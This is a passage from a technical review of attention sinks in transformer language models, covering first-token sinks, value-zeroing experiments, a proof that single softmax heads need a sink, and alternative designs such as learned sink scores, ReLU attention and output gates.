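The sink depends almost entirely on the first token's position vector and hardly at all on which word is there. The two swaps show that later layers respond to that vector after the MLP has processed it. Removing the query biases still leaves nearly half of the sink, so other components must contribute. One candidate is the part of the query that varies with the text, which is the part changed by the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found.

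This circuit cannot be the general explanation, because sinks also occur in models without query biases, without MLPs and without position vectors, as Ran-Milo and colleagues point out. They describe how GPT-2 produces a sink but do not explain why training favours one.

*Llama* models have no position vectors to mark the first position. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.2-3B, moving the BOS token to position 16 creates a sink there from layer 1 on, so in this model the token itself matters. On texts that repeat a single word, none of the paper's five models formed a sink at the first position. Inserting one different word raised a sink score (maximum 1) from zero to between 0.68 and 0.80 in two Llama models and to between 0.42 and 0.55 in Qwen2-7B, but the score stayed near zero in Pythia-1B.

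The first token does not become an attention sink when every token in the text is the same. All the value vectors are then identical, and any weighted average of them is that same vector, so every position ends up with the same state and the first cannot stand out. Once the text contains a different word, later positions receive a mixture of values, while the first still receives only its own.

The enormous entries in GPT-2 are massive activations, which many models have at their sink tokens. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* finds that these activations keep the token's state nearly constant from layer to layer. That would make the sink easy to learn, because each head only has to map one fixed vector to a strong key and a weak value. But sinks can exist without massive activations, as the same paper shows by changing where the model normalises the residual stream. In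 the toy models of Guo and colleagues, a different optimiser removed the state vectors with very large norms but left the sinks.

### Setting the first token's value to zero

If the first token's value is small only so that attending to it has no effect, replacing it with zero should not hurt performance. Fu and colleagues tried this on two Qwen3 models, either in all heads or only in those that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention on average. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over nine benchmarks, with the MMLU exam listed separately.

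| Heads with the first value set to zero | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, MMLU | Qwen3-14B, average | Qwen3-14B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 75.4 | 66.9 | 79.1 |
| Those above 75% | 70.4 | 75.5 | 67.1 | 79.1 |
| All | 64.1 | 50.3 | 65.9 | 74.7 |

Heads with a strong sink evidently don't need the first token's value. Fu and colleagues also describe the loss from zeroing it in all heads as negligible. That is fair for the larger model's average, but not for Qwen3-8B, whose MMLU score fell by 25 points. The first token's value must do something useful in heads that attend to it only moderately.

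The test is also mild. The researchers changed the value after the model had stored the prompt's keys and values, so the model had apparently read the prompt with the original value.

### Values that point away from the rest

Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that the first token's value is useful because it points slightly away from the values of the other tokens, which point slightly towards one another. A head can therefore use the first token to subtract some of what it reads from other tokens.

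Let $\alpha$ be the attention on the first token, $v$ the vector the head writes for it, and $u$ the weighted average of what the head writes for all other sources. The output is $o = \alpha v + (1-\alpha)u$, and its squared length is

$$\|o\|^2 = \alpha^2\|v\|^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,v\cdot u + (1-\alpha)^2\|u\|^2.$$

The middle term is negative when $v$ and $u$ point in opposing directions. Take lengths of 0.2 for $v$ and 1 for $u$, and a cosine of −0.5 between them, so that $v \cdot u = -0.1$. Then

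$$\|o\|^2 = 0.04\alpha^2 - 0.2\alpha(1-\alpha) + (1-\alpha)^2 = 1.24\alpha^2 - 2.2\alpha + 1.$$

This is smallest at $\alpha \approx 0.89$, where its derivative, $2.48\alpha - 2.2$, is zero. The output there has a length of about 0.156, less than the 0.2 that the head would write if it gave the first token all its attention. The table compares this case with one where the first token's value is exactly zero.

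| Attention on the first token | Output length, opposing value | Output length, zero value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.458 | 0.500 |
| 0.80 | 0.183 | 0.200 |
| 0.89 | 0.156 | 0.110 |
| 0.95 | 0.171 | 0.050 |
| 1.00 | 0.200 | 0 |

With these numbers, the opposing value gives a shorter output than a value of zero as long as the first token gets less than about 83% of the attention. Above that, zero is better because the other tokens contribute so little that the opposing value becomes the larger part of the output.

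The cosine of −0.5 is more negative than the −0.2 that Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured between the first token's value and individual other values. Averaging the other values makes the cosine more negative, because it keeps what they have in common and dilutes the rest. For example, if many values of length 1 have a cosine of 0.2 with one another and −0.2 with the first token's value, their average has a length of $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$, and its cosine with the first token's value is $-0.2/0.45 \approx -0.45$.

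In Llama-3.1-8B, the measured output lengths follow the curve well. The negative cosines are better evidence of opposition than the minimum below full attention. That minimum is weak evidence because the output in the example would still be shortest at $\alpha \approx 0.96$ if $v$ were perpendicular to $u$.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether the first token's value matters by scaling it down towards zero in layers 2 to 30 while the model read 128 web texts. The further they reduced it, the worse the model predicted the text. They suggest that this value counteracts the drift that builds up when a head gives a little attention to many irrelevant tokens. Because those tokens' values share a direction, their small contributions add up instead of averaging out. As evidence, they show that when the first token's value is zero, the outputs of quiet heads fall within the range of directions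 typical of the other tokens' values. The arithmetic nearly guarantees this result, though, because what remains is a positively weighted average of those values.

### Whether the findings conflict

The two papers' results agree more than their conclusions do. Fu and colleagues found no loss only when they restricted the change to heads with strong sinks. Going by the example, such heads should gain little or nothing from an opposing value. Cunningham and Muça Cirone changed all heads in the affected layers, as in the last row of the Qwen3 results, and both experiments found that this did harm.

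The theory of Guo and colleagues also allows a value to be small and opposing at once. In their simplified model, training of the BOS token's value ends at

$$\beta_k = c - e^{-s} M_k\,\xi_k$$

for some constant $c$. Substituting this into the earlier expression makes the head add $e^{s}c/(e^{s}+n)$ to every logit alike, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Apart from the harmless constant, the value is exactly the negative of whatever leaks in from the other sources, scaled to the attention it gets. It has to be small because the leak is small. If the first token gets 90% of the attention, for instance, $v = -u/9$ cancels the rest completely.

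The simplified model assumes that the other sources always contain the same mix of characters. In real text the mix changes, so one fixed vector can cancel only what the leaks have in common. The shared direction in Llama's value vectors is a plausible candidate for that common part.

The papers disagree about the purpose of the first token's value. Fu and colleagues conclude that the model suppresses it so that attention to the first token changes nothing. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) summarises a related view that these near-zero updates keep the states of different positions from blending too much over many layers. Cunningham and Muça Cirone regard the value as an active suppressor.

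Neither experiment isolates the effect of this opposition, because setting a value to zero also removes its other effects. Later layers may rely on the vector as a constant offset, or it may carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites evidence for the second possibility from models that process images and text, where the sink seems to encode global information that affects the output. A more specific test would remove only the part of the value vector that opposes the other tokens, keep the vector's length the same, and measure the loss separately for heads with strong and weak sinks.

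## Whether softmax attention needs a sink, and designs that allow zero

Many heads in trained language models output almost nothing by attending to the first token, which acts as a sink. Training may simply favour this solution, or softmax may make it necessary. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a single softmax head has no other solution on one simple task. The proof does not cover several heads working together, and some newer designs let even a single head output zero without a sink.

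### The trigger task

Ran-Milo modelled the task on heads such as one in Gemma 7B that acts at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the BOS token. Each input is a sequence of vectors. In each vector, three entries mark the token as BOS, the trigger or an ordinary token, and the rest hold random content. The trigger occurs once, at a random position after the first. The model must output the average of all vectors from position 2 through the trigger when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position. For example, if the trigger is at position 3, and the content is 4 at position 2 and 2 at position 3, the correct output at position 3 is 3.

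The main theorem concerns a single softmax head without an MLP or a residual connection. Let $a_{t1}$ be the weight that position $t$ gives to the BOS token. For any $\epsilon, \delta > 0$, there is an $\eta > 0$ such that every head whose largest error on any possible input is at most $\eta$ satisfies

$$a_{t1} \ge 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{at every position } t \text{ without the trigger}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the inputs. The theorem assumes a fixed sequence length of at least four and at least two content entries, drawn independently from a continuous distribution with bounded density. For a stack of such layers, Ran-Milo proves less: at least one layer must have a sink at one or more positions without the trigger.

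The proof for one layer works by contradiction:

1. Position 1 can attend only to itself and must output zero, so the BOS token's value must be close to zero.
2. Suppose that some position without the trigger keeps giving an ordinary token a fixed share of its attention, such as 5%, however small the error becomes. In a shorter sequence without the other ordinary tokens, this token would get at least as much attention and have almost nothing to cancel it. The output must still be near zero there, so the token's value must be near zero too.
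3. If this happens with positive probability, it happens for two tokens $z$ and $z'$ that differ clearly in one content entry and nowhere else.
4. Put each of them at position 2, followed by the same trigger. The correct outputs differ by $(z - z')/2$. But the BOS token, $z$ and $z'$ all have values near zero, so the head can output only multiples of the trigger's value. With two content entries to choose from, at least one difference does not lie along that value, so the head must get one of the outputs wrong.

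Attention to ordinary tokens must therefore approach zero as the error does, so the attention must go to the BOS token instead. A further argument covers the positions after the trigger by moving the trigger to the end of the sequence.

ReLU attention solves the same task without a sink. It sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one. Let $g_t$ be 1 at the trigger and 0 elsewhere, and let $u_j$ be 1 for ordinary tokens and 0 otherwise. From position 2 onwards, the weights are

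$$a_{tj} = \frac{\max(0, s_{tj})}{t-1}, \qquad s_{tj} = g_t\,(g_j + u_j).$$

At a position without the trigger, $g_t = 0$, so every weight is exactly zero. At the trigger, every token except the BOS token has a score of 1 and a weight of $1/(t-1)$, which gives the average. The design includes the division by $t-1$ because ReLU attention cannot compute an average by itself.

Ran-Milo also trained models on sequences of 16 vectors. A single softmax head gave the BOS token nearly all its attention wherever the trigger was absent, while a ReLU head reached comparable accuracy and gave the BOS token almost no attention. Softmax and ReLU models with residual connections and two layers of two heads each differed in the same way. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads each, sinks formed in every layer, but one head in the last layer gave the BOS token almost no attention.

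### The null value and the decision to use it

Ran-Milo's theorem derives concentrated attention from a task, whereas a lemma by Fesser and colleagues assumes concentrated attention and derives the source's value. If a source $s$ receives all the attention, the head outputs $v_s$, so an exact no-op requires $v_s = 0$. Their bound in the first section of this reference extends this result to sources that receive almost all the attention.

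Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, prove a bound in the other direction. Let one source have a value of length at most $c_0$, and let all other values have a component of at least $c_1$ in some shared direction. An output of length at most $\delta < c_1$ then requires a weight on that source of at least

$$\frac{c_1 - \delta}{c_0 + c_1}.$$

With $c_0 = 0.05$, $c_1 = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.86. The shared direction matters because it keeps the other values from cancelling one another. The values in Llama-3.1-8B tend only weakly to point the same way, so real heads may have more freedom than the bound implies.

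Fesser and colleagues studied how a head learns to output zero only some of the time. In their conditional damping task, a single head reads 32 random vectors. It must output zero at positions where the vector points along a fixed direction and copy the vector at all other positions. One token's value shrank towards zero, and the QK circuit developed one dominant direction, which is consistent with only the positions that require zero attending to that token. When almost no targets were zero, no such direction stood out.

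The sink formed fastest when about half of the positions required an output of zero, but it still formed when 10% or 90% did. It also formed when the target was a shrunken copy of the vector instead of zero. A null token also helps with this target, because a head that splits its attention equally between the null token and its own position writes a half-sized copy.

A variant of the task separates the null value from the decision to use it by supplying a dedicated token at the start. At some positions the head had to leave the residual stream unchanged, and at others it had to erase the stream by writing its negative. The head put 99.3% of its attention on the dedicated token at positions where the stream had to stay unchanged, and 1.2% at the others. After the output matrix, the dedicated token's value had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.9 for ordinary tokens.

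| Intervention | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Set the dedicated token's value to zero | 0.019 |
| Give it the value of an ordinary token | 0.500 |
| Redistribute its attention to the other tokens | 0.144 |

A large value in the same place would thus have had a large effect, and the head outputs almost nothing only because the value is small. The researchers provided such a token and exempted it from the loss, so the experiment does not show that the head needed one.

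### How far the proofs reach

The theorem guarantees a sink only when the error is very small. By the constants in Ran-Milo's proof, guaranteeing 90% attention to the BOS token in 16-token sequences requires an error below about 0.00004, even in the most favourable case. Training stopped once the error was below 0.01. The trained heads still formed sinks, but the proof does not explain why at that accuracy. The required error shrinks exponentially with the number of stacked layers. At 32 layers it is around $10^{-33}$, so the proof implies nothing about deep models in practice.

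The task also determines where the sink forms. The BOS token must have a value of zero because position 1 must output zero, and no ordinary token can have a value of zero because the output at the trigger depends on the content of every ordinary token. A head whose output never depends on the content of commas could use a comma as its null token instead.

The single-head theorem doesn't hold for two heads. In one counterexample, heads A and B have opposite OV circuits that both map the BOS token to zero. At positions without the trigger, both heads give every source a score of 0, so they spread their attention evenly and their outputs cancel exactly. At the trigger, head A attends evenly to everything except the BOS token and writes the average, while head B attends to the BOS token and writes nothing. At position 16, the BOS token gets only 6% of each head's attention unless the trigger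 is there. This pair closely resembles the cancelling pair in Anthropic's toy model, except that it responds to the current token instead of an earlier one.

An MLP can also supply the zero. Let one head write the average at every position, into dimensions of the residual stream that hold nothing else. For each entry $o$ of its output, two neurons can then subtract

$$\max(0,\, o - 2g_t) - \max(0,\, -o - 2g_t).$$

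Without the trigger, this equals $o$, so the MLP erases the output. At the trigger, it is zero as long as $o$ lies between −1 and 1, as it does in Ran-Milo's experiments, so the MLP leaves the average unchanged. No position after the first needs to attend to the BOS token.

So in this kind of task, softmax forces a sink only when a single head must output zero on its own. Ran-Milo's larger models could have used cancelling heads, but training mostly produced sinks. In the regression models described earlier, training produced opposite heads. Neither result shows which solution a language model will learn for a given behaviour.

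Ran-Milo warns that penalising attention to the BOS token may harm such heads or lead the model to build an equivalent sink elsewhere. Given the constructions above, the model could also replace a visible sink with heads whose outputs cancel, which are harder to find.

### What each design can set to zero

The table compares designs on a case where a head should be silent, with three sources that all have a score of −5.

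| Design | What can be exactly zero | Total weight on the three sources |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Nothing | 1 |
| Sparsemax | Single weights, but not all | 1 |
| Softmax with an added 1 | Nothing | 0.020 |
| Softmax with a learned sink score of 2 | Nothing | 0.003 |
| Sigmoid attention | Nothing | 0.020 |
| ReLU attention or Softpick | All weights | 0 |
| Softmax with an output gate | Nothing | 1, before the gate |
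| Zero-vector tokens | The weight and output of an all-zero token | About 1 for other tokens |

Rounding can turn a very small softmax weight into zero. Sparsemax produces exact zeros by subtracting a threshold from every score and setting negative results to zero. It chooses the threshold so that the remaining weights sum to one. For scores of 0.5, 0.3 and −2, the threshold is −0.1 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Lowering every score by 100 lowers the threshold by the same amount and leaves the weights unchanged. Because the weights must sum to one, at least one source always keeps some weight. Entmax has the same limitation.

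Ran-Milo's proof extends to any weights whose sum stays above some positive constant, provided that adding a source never increases another source's weight. Sparsemax meets both conditions, so it still needs a sink on the trigger task even though it can give individual tokens zero weight. Differential attention does not meet the second condition, because adding a source can reduce the weight that the head subtracts from another source and so increase that source's net weight.

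### Adding a null token to the softmax

Miller's proposal from 2023 adds 1 to the denominator:

$$\tilde a_{tj} = \frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{1 + \sum_k e^{s_{tk}}}.$$

Since $e^0 = 1$, this is an ordinary softmax with one more source whose score is always 0 and whose value is zero. *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens* gets the same result by appending a token with a zero key and a zero value to ordinary attention, which adds exactly 1 to the denominator and shrinks all the other weights. In the first section's example, three scores of −100 on the values 5, 2 and 1 gave an output of 2.67. With the added 1, that output is practically zero. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the output falls only from 3.91 to 3.58.

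A learned sink score replaces the 1 with $e^{b}$, where each head learns its own number $b$. The hybrid models in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) start training with $b = 0$, which is Miller's version. Write $Z$ for the ordinary denominator $\sum_k e^{s_{tk}}$. Then

$$\frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{Z + e^{b}} = \frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{Z} \cdot \frac{Z}{Z + e^{b}} = a_{tj}\,\sigma(\ln Z - b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

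*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) and Fu and colleagues both prove that the learned sink is equivalent to ordinary attention multiplied by a gate. The gate opens when the real tokens' scores are high enough relative to $b$. It scales all the weights by the same factor, which is why *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes the control it gives as limited.

This gate also depends on the length of the text. If $b = 0$ and every token has a score of −5, the gate is 0.40 with 100 tokens and 0.99 with 10,000. To keep its output near zero in long texts, a head needs lower scores or a higher $b$. A sink at the first token is more flexible in one respect. Its score depends on the query, so MLP neurons can raise it at particular positions, while the learned score $b$ is the same at every position.

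The evidence on learned sinks is mixed. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a learned sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The learned sink did not consistently improve perplexity, and the developers left it out of their final design. Fu and colleagues report, based on attention maps, that learned sinks eliminate the first-token sink in OpenAI's gpt-oss. However, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds sinks in gpt-oss-20b whose strength rises and falls from layer to layer.

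These results are compatible if a learned sink replaces the first token in only some heads. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* suggests that in the other heads, the model may still use the BOS token to supply a constant offset, which the learned sink cannot do because it has no value vector.

Luo and colleagues add the 1 in two places, the softmax over tokens and a second softmax that weighs the outputs of earlier layers. They also lower the weight of layers whose heads are mostly silent. Across three language models, the full method reduced the largest activations by an average of 82% compared with the same architecture without it, and it greatly reduced the damage from storing numbers at low precision. They had found unusually strong sinks in that architecture, so an ordinary transformer would probably gain less.

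### Weights that need not sum to one

Sigmoid attention computes each weight from its own score as $\sigma(s_{tj})$, so the weights don't depend on each other and can all be tiny at once. But a score of 0 gives a weight of 0.5, so a token with a zero key still contributes to the output, and many small weights add up in a long text.

Rectified designs can give weights of exactly zero with finite scores. ReLU attention sets every weight to zero when no score is positive. Softpick still normalises its weights. It subtracts 1 from each score's exponential, sets negative differences to zero, and divides by the sum of all the differences' absolute values. Its weights are also all zero when no score is positive, and its designers report neither sinks nor massive activations. In Ran-Milo's experiments, ReLU attention removed sinks without losing accuracy on the trigger task, but that task is too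 small to show how well the design models language.

### Gates on the output

An output gate leaves the softmax alone and multiplies the head's result by a number that the model computes from the residual stream at the destination. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 versions. With $x_t$ as the normalised stream and $w$ as a learned vector, the simplest one replaces the head's output $o_t$ with

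$$\sigma(w \cdot x_t)\, o_t.$$

The sigmoid is never exactly zero, but an input of −10 cuts the output to 0.005% of its size. The sigmoid suits the trigger task well because the destination's own vector encodes whether the trigger is there. It would not be enough for Shlegeris's exclusive-or circuit, where the token that switches a head off is at another position and the destination is always Q.

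The table shows results for models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens.

| Version | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| More query heads instead of a gate | 201 million | 5.953 | 58.45 |
| One gate per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| A gate for every entry of each head's output | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.82 |
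| An added term instead of a multiplier | 201 million | 5.821 | 60.06 |

The gate also reduced the average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. A gate that rarely came close to zero left it at 45%, so the sink disappears when heads have another way to output nearly zero, as the no-op account predicts. The added term in the last row cannot scale down a head's output, yet it achieved about three quarters of the best version's improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement in quality to the gate's nonlinearity as well as its near-zero values.

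Gates also made training more stable. In one comparison at a high learning rate, only the ungated model failed to train. Gating helped less at the usual learning rate, where it lowered perplexity from 6.18 to 6.13 in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens.

Giving heads another way to output zero does not remove every sink. When Fesser and colleagues added gates to an image model, sinks with near-zero values fell from 0.25 per image to none, but sinks with large values, which send the same vector to many positions, rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Accuracy on ImageNet image classification rose from 60.2% to 61.0%, while results on one of two image segmentation tests got slightly worse.

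### Tokens that take no part

*From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens* addresses a different problem, which is how to make a token inert instead of a head. Its design, OAttention, gives each token a presence

$$p_j = \frac{\|h_j\|^2}{\tau + \|h_j\|^2},$$

where $h_j$ is the token's vector and $\tau$ is a small constant. The presence of a source multiplies its exponential in both the numerator and the denominator, and the presence of the destination multiplies the output. A token whose vector is exactly zero therefore receives no attention and writes nothing, and adding it to a text changes nothing for the other tokens.

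For tokens with long vectors, the presence is close to 1 and the attention weights still sum to almost 1, so a head that should output zero at such a position still needs a sink or some other way to do it. Adding the design to a pretrained model for tabular data, without retraining, raised the prediction error by an average of 0.09% over 18 tests. The change therefore does little harm there, but the tests did not check whether sinks disappear.

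### Which designs released models use

The extra softmax term in gpt-oss and MiMo-V2-Flash is a learned sink score. Every head in gpt-oss has one, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Fu and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4 as also using this design.

A learned sink may be especially useful in DeepSeek-V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes attention in which one vector, normalised just before use, serves as both key and value. A source therefore can't combine a strong key with a small value vector, so without a learned sink, a head would have to rely on its output matrix or on cancellation between values to output zero.

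Fu and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as using output gates, while the earlier Qwen3 and the Llama 2 and 3 models use ordinary softmax. Motif 3 uses differential attention. These models rely on near-zero outputs or subtraction rather than rectified weights, which can all be exactly zero.

Fu and colleagues found that models use their heads unevenly under ordinary softmax, and this persists with the newer designs. In gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next, a minority of heads had high gate values and many others had nearly closed gates.
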